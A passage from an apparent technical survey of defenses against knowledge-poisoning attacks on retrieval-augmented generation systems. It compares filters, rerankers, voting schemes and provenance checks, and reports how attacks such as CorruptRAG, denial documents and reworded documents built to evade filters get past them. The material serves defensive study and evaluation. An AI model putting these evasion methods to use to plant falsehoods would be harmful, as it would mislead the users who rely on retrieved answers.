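The reranker also raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4% when there was no attack, so it is worth using even when none is expected. It nearly eliminated the simpler version of CorruptRAG, which had been the most successful attack without a reranker. But it stopped only a quarter of the otherwise successful attacks that used plain disinformation, meaning false articles written by a language model with no attempt to make them rank highly. A reranker measures relevance, so it can still rank these articles highly because they are fluent and on topic. With the reranker in place, plain disinformation succeeded about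 nine times as often as the simpler version of CorruptRAG.

The main comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reranker from the effect of adding the question to every passage. If adding the question matters more, a system that only adds a reranker will get less protection than the table suggests.

Yang and colleagues then wrote poisoned documents designed to get past rerankers. On NQ, these succeeded for 63.0% of questions when the attacker had no access to the reranker and for 72.2% when the attacker could use it to refine the text. With a single poisoned document per question, the success rate was 58.6%. The reranker's strong results against older attacks are therefore weak evidence of how well it would work against attackers who expect a reranker.

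### When false documents are rare

Even a detector that works as well in use as in its test can produce mostly false alarms, because false documents make up a far larger share of tests than of most collections. In one of the tests by Hong and colleagues, a quarter of the passages were false. Their discriminator caught 64.8% of the false passages (recall), and 95.8% of the passages it marked were false (precision).

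Those two figures determine the false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 passages, 250 are false, and the discriminator catches 162 of them. If those 162 are 95.8% of the passages it marks, it marks about 169 in total, including 7 genuine ones. Seven out of 750 genuine passages is a false-positive rate of just under 1%.

If π is the share of passages that are false, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

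precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 100,000 passages, on the assumption that r and f stay the same.

| Share of passages that are false | False passages caught | Genuine passages marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16,205 | 716 | 96% |
| 5% | 3,241 | 906 | 78% |
| 1% | 648 | 944 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 953 | 6% |

If one passage in 1,000 is false, about 15 of every 16 passages the same discriminator flags as false are genuine.

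The relevant share of poisoned documents is their share of the retrieved passages, which can be much higher than their share of the corpus. But they turn up mostly in results for the questions an attacker has targeted, so an operator who receives few such questions will see long stretches in which every alarm is false.

Many published filters have higher false-positive rates than this discriminator. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which flags the whole set of documents retrieved for a question if the same influential words recur across them. At a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of poisoned sets and flagged 13% of clean ones. If an attacker targeted one question in 1,000, TRACE would raise more than 130 false alarms for each attack it caught. Its false-positive rate rose to 39%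 on 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the right answer. A stricter setting lowered the overall rate to about 8%, or about 80 false alarms per 1,000 questions.

Small error rates per passage also add up over a question. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% means that about 5% of questions with five genuine passages lose at least one. RAGuard examines 15 passages, and on NQ without an attack it wrongly removed 4.3% of them. By the same calculation, nearly half of all questions would lose at least one genuine passage. Cheng and colleagues report that these removals hardly affected the answers, because most of the passages were irrelevant or of low quality. But if only one document covers a subject, wrongly removing it can leave the system unable to answer.

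### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory. Let p be the probability that a document is false, C_miss the cost of letting a false document through and C_block the cost of removing a genuine one. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block. Removal is the better choice when

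p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ), where ρ = C_miss / C_block

If the two errors are equally bad, ρ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is about 4.8%. A hospital's drug information system might choose a high ρ, because a false dose can injure a patient and several genuine documents probably give the right dose. A company searching old project files might choose a low ρ, because each fact may be in only one file.

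The rule requires a p that is correct where the system runs, but most discriminators report a p that fits their training data. An operator can correct for a different share of false documents by adjusting the odds, p / (1 − p). Suppose a discriminator trained on data with one false document for every three genuine ones gives a document a p of 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If there is one false document for every 999 genuine ones in use, false documents are 333 times rarer relative to genuine ones, so the corrected odds are 9 / 333 = 0.027, or a p of 2.6%. That is below the removal threshold of 4.8% for ρ = 20, so the system should keep the document even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong removal. With this ρ and this share of false documents, it should remove only documents with an original p above about 94%.

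This correction assumes that false documents are rarer in use than in training but otherwise similar, and an attacker can make them different. The padded documents in the medical test scored very low because they looked different from those in training, and no adjustment for rarity would have fixed that.

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can work from measured error rates instead. If one passage in 1,000 is false, the discriminator by Hong and colleagues wrongly removes about 15 genuine passages for each false one it catches. That setting makes sense only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a wrong removal. Otherwise the operator would do better with a threshold that removes fewer passages, or with no filter.

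Tests with an obvious cue can't show whether a threshold is well chosen. Kumar and Sahaym compared a fixed threshold of 50% with cost-based thresholds in 26 combinations of corpus and attack. In 12 of them, the decisions were identical for every document. In five of the 12, the thresholds were the same because both kinds of error had the same cost. In the other seven, no document's score fell between the thresholds, since an obvious cue pushes scores close to 0 or 1. Scores were more spread out on legal documents with the length cue removed, and there the cost-based threshold reduced the total cost of errors by 38%.

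### Fluent falsehoods and outside knowledge

A careful attacker leaves no sign of tampering in the text. Replacing "Lindqvist" with "Okafor" in "Lindqvist has directed the museum since 2019" leaves the grammar and style the same, so a discriminator that knows nothing about the museum can do no better than chance at telling which version is false, however much it has trained on other documents.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested how well style alone reveals false text. Grover, a language model trained on news, wrote short answers to questions about CNN articles, and people labelled each answer true or false. Because the same model had written both kinds, its style did not show which were false. A detector based on Grover and trained on such examples told them apart with 71% accuracy. In a second test,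 Schuster and colleagues reversed statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing words such as "not". The detector's accuracy was 53% with two changes per article and 65% with six or ten. Yet the same kind of detector was highly accurate at spotting a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article.

An accuracy of 71% is well above chance, and Grover probably achieved it by detecting answers that didn't fit the rest of the article or what it had learned about the news. Current language models contain far more knowledge than Grover did and should detect more false statements about well-known subjects. That extra knowledge doesn't help with obscure subjects, private files and recent events, which are the main reasons to use retrieval.

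A text-only detector therefore cannot recognize a fluent, plausible and internally consistent falsehood when it lacks the relevant facts. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a trusted reference, a second collection or a record of who wrote the document. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, the false text also fooled human readers, and being able to look things up helped them.

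## Choosing a defense: results under the same attacks, and costs

A filter's results depend heavily on how the test documents were written, so an operator cannot choose a defense by comparing figures from separate papers. Studies that run several defenses against the same attacks are a better guide. Two large studies of this kind reached different results for TrustRAG and RobustRAG, apparently because one used five planted documents per question and the other used one.

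### Seven defenses against five planted documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing 13 attacks against seven defenses on five question sets and ten expanded versions of them. Some of its researchers also worked on CorruptRAG. Five of the attacks plant false claims, and the others plant hidden commands or try to make the system refuse to answer. GPT-4o-mini answered from five retrieved passages, and a judge model scored the answers.

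Two of the defenses have the generator check the passages against its parametric knowledge:

- InstructRAG does this in one prompt. The model must explain how the passages support its answer and judge whether they are useful. If they are useless or harmful, it answers from its own knowledge.
- Astute RAG uses three calls. The model writes down what it already knows about the question, merges that text with the retrieved passages, and answers from the result.

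The table shows averages over the five original question sets, calculated from the published results. The norm check removes passages with unusually long embeddings, since a long embedding can raise a passage's score when the retriever uses a dot product.

| Defense | Attack success, Zou and colleagues' attack | Attack success, fluent CorruptRAG | Correct answers, Zou and colleagues' attack | Correct answers, no poison retrieved |
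|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 94% | 15% | 98% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 70% | 90% | 18% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | 75% | 94% | 14% | 98% |
| Norm check | 74% | 94% | 14% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 63% | 73% | 30% | 93% |
| Astute RAG | 60% | 70% | 34% | 94% |
| RobustRAG | 35% | 43% | 44% | 79% |
| TrustRAG | 7% | 7% | 67% | 72% |

The last column comes from tests of an attack whose documents never reached the top five, so it shows roughly how each defense handles ordinary questions. The real losses are probably somewhat smaller, because Zhang and colleagues chose these questions from those the undefended system was willing to answer.

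Paraphrasing and the two simple filters hardly helped. InstructRAG and Astute RAG did not stop most attacks, although both nearly eliminated several of the attacks that cause refusals. RobustRAG roughly halved attack success, which is better than expected because poisoned passages filled 93% to 100% of the retrieved slots and should have won any vote. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini sometimes rejected a false passage when reading it alone.

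The undefended system did even worse when a stronger model wrote the poisoned documents. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded on 62% of NQ questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote them and on 84% when GPT-4.1 did. Zhang and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini mainly because it cost about $10 per question set, compared with $96 for GPT-4.1.

TrustRAG had by far the lowest attack success rate but also gave the fewest correct answers to ordinary questions. Its logs show that the first stage often removed all five passages, even when all were genuine, leaving the model to answer only from what it had learned in training.

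The expanded question sets support this explanation. For each question, Zhang and colleagues added 5 or 30 correct texts to the corpus. The table gives accuracy followed by attack success for fluent CorruptRAG on NQ.

| Correct texts added per question | No defense | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4%, 88% | 46%, 26% | 70%, 4% |
| 5 | 36%, 50% | 72%, 8% | 71%, 5% |
| 30 | 74%, 20% | 79%, 7% | 71%, 6% |

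The undefended system and RobustRAG improved as the corpus gained correct texts, but TrustRAG's accuracy barely changed. With 30 texts added, TrustRAG answered fewer questions correctly than the undefended system. With five added, its first stage wrongly removed 78% to 100% of genuine passages, depending on the attack. It should remove fewer from a real collection, because here one model had written all the added texts and each began with the question, so they resembled each other as closely as planted documents do.

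### One document that disputes the right answer

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five of these defenses against a single planted document per question. The document states the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. In one example, a television season has 23 episodes, and the document dismisses 23 as an old miscount. They used 100 questions from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, all of which the system answered correctly without an attack. The table shows attack success averaged over the three datasets.

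| Generator | No defense | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 81% | 87% | 56% | 24% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 78% | 79% | 51% | 26% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 76% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 61% | 20% | 41% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 60% | 22% | 41% | 20% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52% | 46% | 23% | 26% | 7% | 51% |

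RobustRAG did best with five of the six generators, and TrustRAG lost most of its advantage. Both studies also tested fluent CorruptRAG with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved passages, so comparing their results can show what changes with the number of planted documents.

| Attack success, fluent CorruptRAG | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, five planted documents | 4% | 9% | 7% |
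| TrustRAG, one planted document | 66% | 75% | 59% |
| RobustRAG, five planted documents | 26% | 38% | 55% |
| RobustRAG, one planted document | 13% | 35% | 9% |

TrustRAG's first stage looks for near-copies, and a single poisoned document has none. In RobustRAG, the genuine passages can outvote that document. One study scored answers with a judge model and the other by text matching, which could explain some of TrustRAG's higher figures with one poisoned document, but not RobustRAG's lower ones.

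The filter in *GuardRAG* has a similar weakness, because it removes only groups of at least three documents. Against five planted documents, it held the success rate of Zou and colleagues' attack to between 0% and 6% with GPT-5 as the generator.

RobustRAG was weaker on HotpotQA's two-fact questions, where the denial attack succeeded 26% to 42% of the time with every generator except DeepSeek-V4-flash.

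Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how many answers were correct under each defense, and a system can have a low attack success rate but still be nearly useless. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) ran a simplified version of RobustRAG at a strict setting on HotpotQA. The attack succeeded on only 1% of questions, but the system answered just 5% correctly.

### When parametric knowledge helps

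Planting a document does not change what the generator learned in training. If it learned that the season had 23 episodes, InstructRAG and Astute RAG give it a chance to rely on that instead of the document. With GPT-5.2, InstructRAG cut the success rate of the denial attack from 69% to 22%, and Astute RAG cut it to 8%. InstructRAG is similar to a warning in the prompt, so its result is more encouraging for warnings than the early tests on GPT-3.5.

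InstructRAG's true attack success rates may be even lower, because its prompt encourages the model to mention the false answer when rejecting it, and text matching counts that mention as a successful attack.

InstructRAG hardly helped Mistral-7B, which probably knows fewer of the answers and follows complicated instructions less well. But missing knowledge cannot fully explain the results for GPT-5-mini, because the attack succeeded on 20% of questions with InstructRAG and 64% of the same questions with Astute RAG. With Astute RAG, the model may have accepted the document's account when it merged the two sources.

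The denial works by leading the model to discard its prior knowledge. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial but kept the false claim, attack success fell by an average of 17 points across four models.

A model has more difficulty rejecting false updates like CorruptRAG's from memory, because its training data can't show whether something has changed since. Against GPT-5.2 with TrustRAG, fluent CorruptRAG succeeded on 72% of questions and the denial attack on 41%. GPT-5.5 was tested only without defenses, and it gave the attacker's answer to 79% of questions under fluent CorruptRAG and 40% under the denial attack.

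With GPT-5.2, even false updates succeeded only 6% of the time against Astute RAG. But these tests contain no genuine updates, so a model that always answered from its own knowledge would have done very well on them, even though it would also ignore genuine updates.

### What each defense costs

The table combines the procedures described so far with the delays that two studies measured. A dash means that neither study gives a figure.

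| Defense | Extra work per question | Preparation | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A sentence in the prompt | None | – |
| InstructRAG | A longer answer with an explanation | None | – |
| Astute RAG | Two more model calls | None | – |
| Query augmentation with CAR | One call to write ten questions, then ten searches and ten generator runs | Tune the threshold | – |
| RobustRAG with keywords, ten passages read singly | Eleven calls instead of one | Choose the group size and threshold | – |
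| Leave-one-out filter by Kumar and colleagues | Six calls to score five passages | None | – |
| TRIS, default filters | Embed the passages again and check word overlap | Set thresholds | About 12 ms |
| TRIS with a model checking each document | A series of model calls | None | 16 to 19 s |
| Trained discriminator | A small model reads each passage | Thousands of labeled examples, and about 0.4 GB of memory for 220 million parameters | 6 ms for a small scorer |
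| DRS, which looks for unusual embeddings | Simple arithmetic | A sample of genuine passages | 0.4 ms |
| RAGDefender | Compare passages | None | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | Group the passages | None | 125 ms |
| RAGuard (2025) | Measure perplexity and similarity | A sample of genuine passages | 487 ms |
| Contradiction filter | Compare every pair of passages with an NLI model | None | 7,258 ms |

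The memory figure assumes two bytes per parameter and a model the size of the one Hong and colleagues used. The discriminator's delay and the last five delays come from Kumar and Sahaym, who ran the filters on a desktop processor without a graphics card. A graphics card would speed up the slow filters considerably. The fastest filter, DRS, missed most of the poisoned documents.

Filters take little time compared with generating an answer. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), answering a question took about 1.9 seconds on an older graphics card, nearly all of it spent on generation. The defense took 5 to 35 milliseconds, so one more generator call would have added over 50 times as much delay.

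Group voting can take less time and computation than you would expect from its number of calls. RobustRAG's calls for separate passages can run at the same time, and each passage goes through the model only once. Query augmentation takes more computation because the generator has to read ten new sets of passages.

A slow check can be worth the wait when attackers adapt. Munir and colleagues reworded the poisoned documents to evade the overlap check in TRIS, and the attack succeeded on 32% of NQ questions. Having a model compare each document with what it already knew cut that to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but added the 16 to 19 seconds shown in the table. Few people would wait that long for a web search, though a lawyer checking a precedent might.

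### Which defense suits which collection

For open web search, the best starting point is to have the model answer from each document separately and take a vote. Popular questions usually have many genuine pages that answer them, so an attacker who gets only one or two pages into the results will usually be outvoted. The operator should count copies of the same story as one source, but avoid filters that remove similar documents, since honest pages on a popular subject also resemble each other. Retrieving more pages does not replace separate answers if the model reads the pages together. With Mistral-7B, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that one poisoned document changed 93% of NQ answers even when the model read it alongside 19 genuine passages.

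A company's own files may state each fact only once, in which case redundancy checks and votes would reject many true answers. The generator's parametric knowledge can't help either, because it doesn't include internal details such as last month's travel policy. The company controls who can add or edit documents, so it should restrict that access and log changes. A fast filter can add some protection, but it should label suspicious documents rather than remove them from the prompt, because one of them may be the only source for the answer.

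The company should also measure the filter's false-positive rate on its own files. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, TrustRAG's first stage removed 1.4% of genuine documents from a medical collection and 66.5% from a financial one, probably because financial reports repeat much of the same wording.

For breaking news, the system should limit retrieval to outlets with a known record, count independent reports, and date each page by when its own crawler first saw it. Astute RAG and TrustRAG are risky here because they rely on the generator's own knowledge, which is out of date on these questions. A plain vote is also risky because most pages may still give the old answer. If only one outlet has reported a change, the system can attribute the claim to that outlet and give the earlier answer beside it. This limits the harm from a false update because the reader sees that the claim has a single source.

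In a medical or legal collection where a wrong answer is worse than none, the operator can accept many more refusals. The system can answer from each document separately and refuse unless at least two independently written sources agree. Cordon-MAS similarly gave more reliable answers but refused many clean questions. A low threshold for removing documents also makes sense here. Kumar and Sahaym describe sending a document to a person for review as an option between keeping and removing it. Their main tests don't use that option, so its benefit is unmeasured.

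The operator should also turn off the fallback to parametric knowledge in InstructRAG, Astute RAG and TrustRAG. Otherwise, when the model rejects the documents, it may answer from memory and give a doctor or lawyer no source to check.

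## Combining defenses and testing the whole system

Every defense has some attack that gets past it, so an operator may want to use several at once. Each extra defense helps only if it stops poisoned documents that the others miss.

### When a second layer helps

Let m₁ be the share of poisoned documents that the first layer misses, m₂ the share of those survivors that the second layer misses, and m₃ the share of the remaining ones that the third layer misses. The share that gets through all three is

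m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Suppose each of three layers, used alone, misses 10% of poisoned documents. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second and third layers each miss 10% of the poisoned documents that reach them, and only 0.1% get through all three. If all three layers look for the same sign, a poisoned document without that sign passes them all. The second and third layers then catch none of the documents the first one missed, and 10% still get through.

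Testing defenses together doesn't always show whether each one adds protection. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, their leave-one-out filter stopped every attack with or without their trained retriever, so the test couldn't show whether adding the retriever helps.

### Three layers that relied on one cue

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defense with three layers:

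1. Document screening looks for repetitive wording, stock phrases such as "verified records", and a word-for-word copy of the user's question. It gives each document a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and removes those that score 0.5 or more.
2. Trust-based reordering ranks the remaining documents by a trust score and drops those below 0.35.
3. Three models from different companies (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer from the documents that are left. If at least two agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it drops the least trusted third of the documents, searches once more and holds a second, final vote.

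The trust score is

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The source score is 1 for a curated source and 0.5 for an unknown one. Consistency is the share of a document's words that also occur in the other retrieved documents. Relevance is the retriever's score for the document.

Mohanty and colleagues tested the system with the documents Zou and colleagues released, five for each of 100 questions. They then changed the documents' presentation but not their false claims, leaving out the copied question and giving each document an ordinary title. The table shows attack success.

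| | NQ, original documents | NQ, changed presentation | HotpotQA, original documents | HotpotQA, changed presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
| TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

Nearly all of the protection came from one part of document screening, the check for a copied question. A copied question adds 0.5 to a document's suspicion score, just enough for removal. Without a copied question, all 500 documents passed the screening on each of three corpora.

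The change weakened the attack on NQ, where its success rate without a defense fell from 79% to 56%, presumably because documents that don't repeat the question rank lower. But the other two layers gave no measurable protection on either dataset. They failed even though the test supplied labels that a real operator would not have. These labels identified the poisoned documents, which lowered their source score from 0.5 to 0.1 and their trust by 0.18.

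### Why the remaining layers failed together

Trust-based reordering and the vote both depend on the retrieved documents as a group, so an attacker who supplies enough of those documents can defeat both.

Mohanty and colleagues expected the consistency score to favor genuine documents as long as fewer than half of the documents were poisoned. They measured the share of poisoned documents at which these began to score higher than genuine ones, and found it was 0.214 on NQ, 0.251 on HotpotQA and 0.558 on MS-MARCO. With five retrieved documents, two poisoned ones are enough to pass this threshold on NQ or HotpotQA, and three are enough on MS-MARCO.

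The balance can tip early because the score counts shared words, and texts written to support one claim share more words than texts by separate authors. MS-MARCO tipped later, probably because its genuine passages are web snippets that overlap more through similar boilerplate. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the tipping point from the average overlap within each group. Their formula predicted a value below 0.214 for MS-MARCO, less than half the measured one, so an operator would have to measure the tipping point on the corpus in use.

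They also set the number of poisoned documents by hand and recorded how often the three models agreed. The table shows the results for 100 NQ questions with five documents each, after the poisoned documents had passed the screening.

| Poisoned documents | Attack success | Average agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
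| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five documents were false. Although the models came from three companies and had different training data, they all read the same documents, and when every document is poisoned, the documents don't contradict one another. The models' agreement therefore measured how consistent the documents were. Models would give more independent answers if each read a different document, as in RobustRAG.

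Disagreement between the models was also a poor sign of poisoning. Even when no documents were poisoned, the models sometimes worded the same fact differently, which triggered a second search. That search discarded a genuine document for 11 of the 100 questions.

It is unclear why attack success on NQ was higher with the defense than without it. Mohanty and colleagues blame the second search, which drops the least trusted documents and would drop genuine ones once poisoned ones score higher. This fits poorly with their own counts, which show that the second search discarded no genuine document for any of the 100 questions when three or more documents were poisoned. The vote may be a better explanation. The undefended system used a single model, but in the defended one the two smaller models outvoted Claude on several questions where Claude had answered correctly or pointed out a contradiction.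 The increase did not recur on HotpotQA, so it is safer to conclude that the defense was useless against this attacker than that it was harmful.

### Adding evidence from outside the text

An attacker controls every word of a poisoned document, so a new layer is more likely to help if it uses evidence the attacker does not control. One such source is the model's parametric knowledge. This is why the slow model check in TRIS still helped when Munir and colleagues reworded the poisoned documents and the word-overlap check removed almost none of them. But the model check keeps any document that the model can't judge, such as one on an unfamiliar subject. Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who know the system's thresholds or embedding model.

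A signed record of a document's origin is another source of outside evidence. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes an open standard for media files, in which a record lists where a file came from, each edit and who signed for it. A hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, ties the record to the file, and forging the signature is computationally infeasible.

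*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) protects government document collections by admitting only documents with a valid signature from a known source. In a test with 500 Natural Questions passages and 63 attack documents, signatures alone cut attack success from 13% to zero for unsigned documents and from 8% to zero for forged signatures. They made no difference against insiders with valid signing keys, whose attacks succeeded on 8% of questions, or on 11% when the insiders also knew the defense.

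Patil's full system also compares new documents with official ones already in the collection, and it stopped all of these attacks. But the comparison also stopped them all without the signatures, so the test doesn't show that a system needs both layers. The test was also small and used simulated signatures and simplified versions of the rival defenses. In another test, an insider changed single numbers in documents already in the collection, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Storing each document's hash when it enters the collection and checking it later would expose such edits.

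Patil also gives a limit on attack success when only a share p of the collection has valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one:

attack success ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without the defense

This is correct when p is 1, because the system then rejects every unsigned document, but it doesn't follow for smaller values. If the system accepts any unsigned documents, five poisoned ones can fill the results for one question even if millions of other documents are signed.

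A valid signature shows who issued a document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the document is true or up to date. An honest museum can sign a staff page that still names last year's director. Someone can also strip the signature from the file. Splitting a document into passages could remove it too, unless the software checks the signature first and stores the result with every passage.

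Most web pages have no record of origin, and a missing record is not evidence of poisoning. As *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) points out, provenance can raise confidence in verified content but cannot label everything else. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four commercial vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that none offers cryptographic records of origin for the documents a system searches. Their tools return citations, but a model writes these, and nothing protects them from tampering.

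Even a simple list of approved documents works only if it covers every route by which text reaches the generator. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules from passages and from an automatically built graph of facts. A filter removed passages from unlisted documents, with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions. But the descriptions in the graph carried no record of their source. When a genuine amendment was missing from the list, its wording still reached the generator through the graph in 14 of the 16 cases that could be measured. Poisoned text also reached the generator through the graph, so operators should check documents before indexing them.

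### A test procedure

The TriShieldRAG results show how much a single attack success rate can hide. An operator can learn more from the following procedure, which builds on the design that Dahal and Xiong used:

1. Ask the same questions with clean and with poisoned documents, and with and without the defense. Keep the model, the prompt and all other settings the same, and save the four answers to each question in full. Ask each question once more with no documents.
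2. Count the wrong answers that the defense prevents and, separately, those that it introduces.
3. Count refusals, on clean documents as well as poisoned ones.
4. Separate answers that endorse the false claim from answers that only mention it.
5. Report the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, measured on clean questions that played no part in setting the threshold.
6. Let the attacker study the defense and rewrite the documents. Confirm that the new versions get past the filter before measuring attack success.
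7. Include falsehoods that occurred naturally, as well as those written for the test.

Testing a defense with several layers requires a run for each combination of layers, so three layers need eight runs. In one test of this kind, the layers affected each other so strongly that no single layer's contribution could be isolated.

### Clean answers as a baseline

Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA results show why the clean runs matter. Text matching found the attacker's answer in 60 of 100 outputs with one poisoned passage per question, but also in 17 of 100 with no poisoned passages. Only 46 of the 60 were new, and 45 of those disappeared when Dahal and Xiong removed the poisoned passages and reran the questions.

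The run with no documents helps show how retrieval itself affects the answers. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested GPT-4o on questions it had answered correctly without documents. GPT-4o got 57% of them wrong when given three false passages. It still got 38% wrong when given three Wikipedia passages, perhaps because some of those passages did not contain the answer. Without the Wikipedia run, an operator would attribute the entire 57% error rate to the false passages.

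### Errors prevented and errors introduced

With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 outputs and added it to 20 others. The number of such outputs stayed at 60, so the defense appeared to have no effect when measured by attack success alone.

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 cases where TrustRAG seemed to have prevented an attack, but only 6 of the 20 where it seemed to have introduced an error. In the other 14, its answer mentioned the false claim but questioned or rejected it. TrustRAG had therefore prevented more errors than it caused.

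The scoring method also changed how the defenses ranked. The table shows how many of 100 outputs contained the attacker's answer and how many a judge model classified as endorsing it. Each question had one poisoned passage.

| Defense | HotpotQA, contains | HotpotQA, endorses | NQ, contains | NQ, endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
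| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |
| Caution in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |

The last row is the clearest evidence so far that a warning can backfire. Telling Llama-3-8B to be careful with unreliable evidence increased its endorsements of the false answer from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on NQ. The test used one prompt and one small model, so it doesn't show that warnings harm larger models.

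The judge is not fully reliable either. It was uncertain about 9 to 13 outputs in each of the eight cases in the table. People who checked a sample of its verdicts agreed with 64 of the 69 that were a clear yes or no. Small differences between the defenses mean little, because the defenses were adapted versions and groups of ten questions shared their planted passages.

Subtracting the clean results from the poisoned ones can also mislead. Let r be the share of outputs that contain the attacker's answer, with p for poisoned documents, c for clean ones, 0 for no defense and 1 for the defense. The apparent benefit is

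(r_p0 − r_c0) − (r_p1 − r_c1)

For TrustRAG on HotpotQA, this calculation gives (60 − 17) − (60 − 29), a benefit of 12 points. The benefit comes entirely from TrustRAG raising the clean rate from 17 to 29, since the rate of poisoned outputs with the attacker's answer stayed at 60. The four rates should therefore be reported separately.

Saving full answers guards against the simpler mistake of missing an attacker's answer because the output was cut short. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software kept only the first line of RobustRAG's answers. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, that version found the attacker's answer in 23 outputs instead of 60.

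### An illustration with 100 questions

This example uses invented numbers to show how a defense can reduce attack success while introducing new errors. An operator asks 100 targeted questions with poisoned documents in the corpus, first without the defense and then with it. Each row shows what happened to one group of answers once the defense was on.

| Answer without the defense | Correct with it | Attacker's answer with it | Another wrong answer with it | Refusal with it | Total |
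|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
| Attacker's answer | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Another wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 16 | 15 | 24 | 100 |

The defense cut attack success from 40% to 16%, but it reduced the number of correct answers from 50 to 45. It stopped 30 of the attacker's answers and introduced 6 new ones. It also turned 4 correct answers into other errors and 10 into refusals.

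A defense's effect on clean questions can matter even more. Suppose attackers target 100 out of 100,000 questions, and the system answers 80% of the clean ones correctly without the defense and 64% with it. The defense prevents a net 24 of the attackers' answers but loses about 16,000 correct ones, which few systems could justify.

### Refusals, thresholds and adaptive attackers

Tests by He show that refusals can be mistaken for protection. One of the layers compared each sentence of an answer with the evidence it cited. Every combination that included this layer met the target for low attack success, but only by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. Accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 points. In the main tests, the layer never found that the evidence contradicted an answer; it only reported that it could not confirm the answer. Judging Cordon-MAS by attack success alone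 would also overstate its protection, because refusals lower attack success.

It is still uncertain how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy on clean questions. Dahal and Xiong's judge could not determine whether its answers were correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions and 139 of 200 clean NQ questions. TrustRAG's answers were often long explanations, which are hard to compare with a short reference answer.

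Detectors need a fixed threshold, set on clean questions before the attack. Dahal and Xiong used 500 clean questions to set theirs and another 200 to check the false-positive rate. The detectors that had failed against five poisoned passages at a 1% false-positive rate did little better at higher false-positive rates. Even at 20%, none of them caught more than 4 of the 96 successful attacks on HotpotQA.

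Testing a defense against an adaptive attacker gives only a lower bound on how badly it can fail, because a better attacker might do more damage. Mohanty and colleagues' attacker made two formatting choices and never used the retriever. In He's study, the adaptive attacker did no better than the ordinary one, which could mean that the defense was strong or that the attacker had adapted poorly.

### Falsehoods that nobody wrote for the test

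*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGUARD, a benchmark whose documents come from real Reddit discussions. (It is unrelated to the two defenses called RAGuard.) The benchmark has 16,331 of these documents and 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, each with a true-or-false verdict based on ratings from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. Many of the misleading posts leave out context, present opinion as fact or refer to a different year, without stating anything plainly false.

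All eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worse with retrieved documents than with none, even though the prompts included a warning that the documents might be irrelevant or false. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved document | Five retrieved documents | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
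| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
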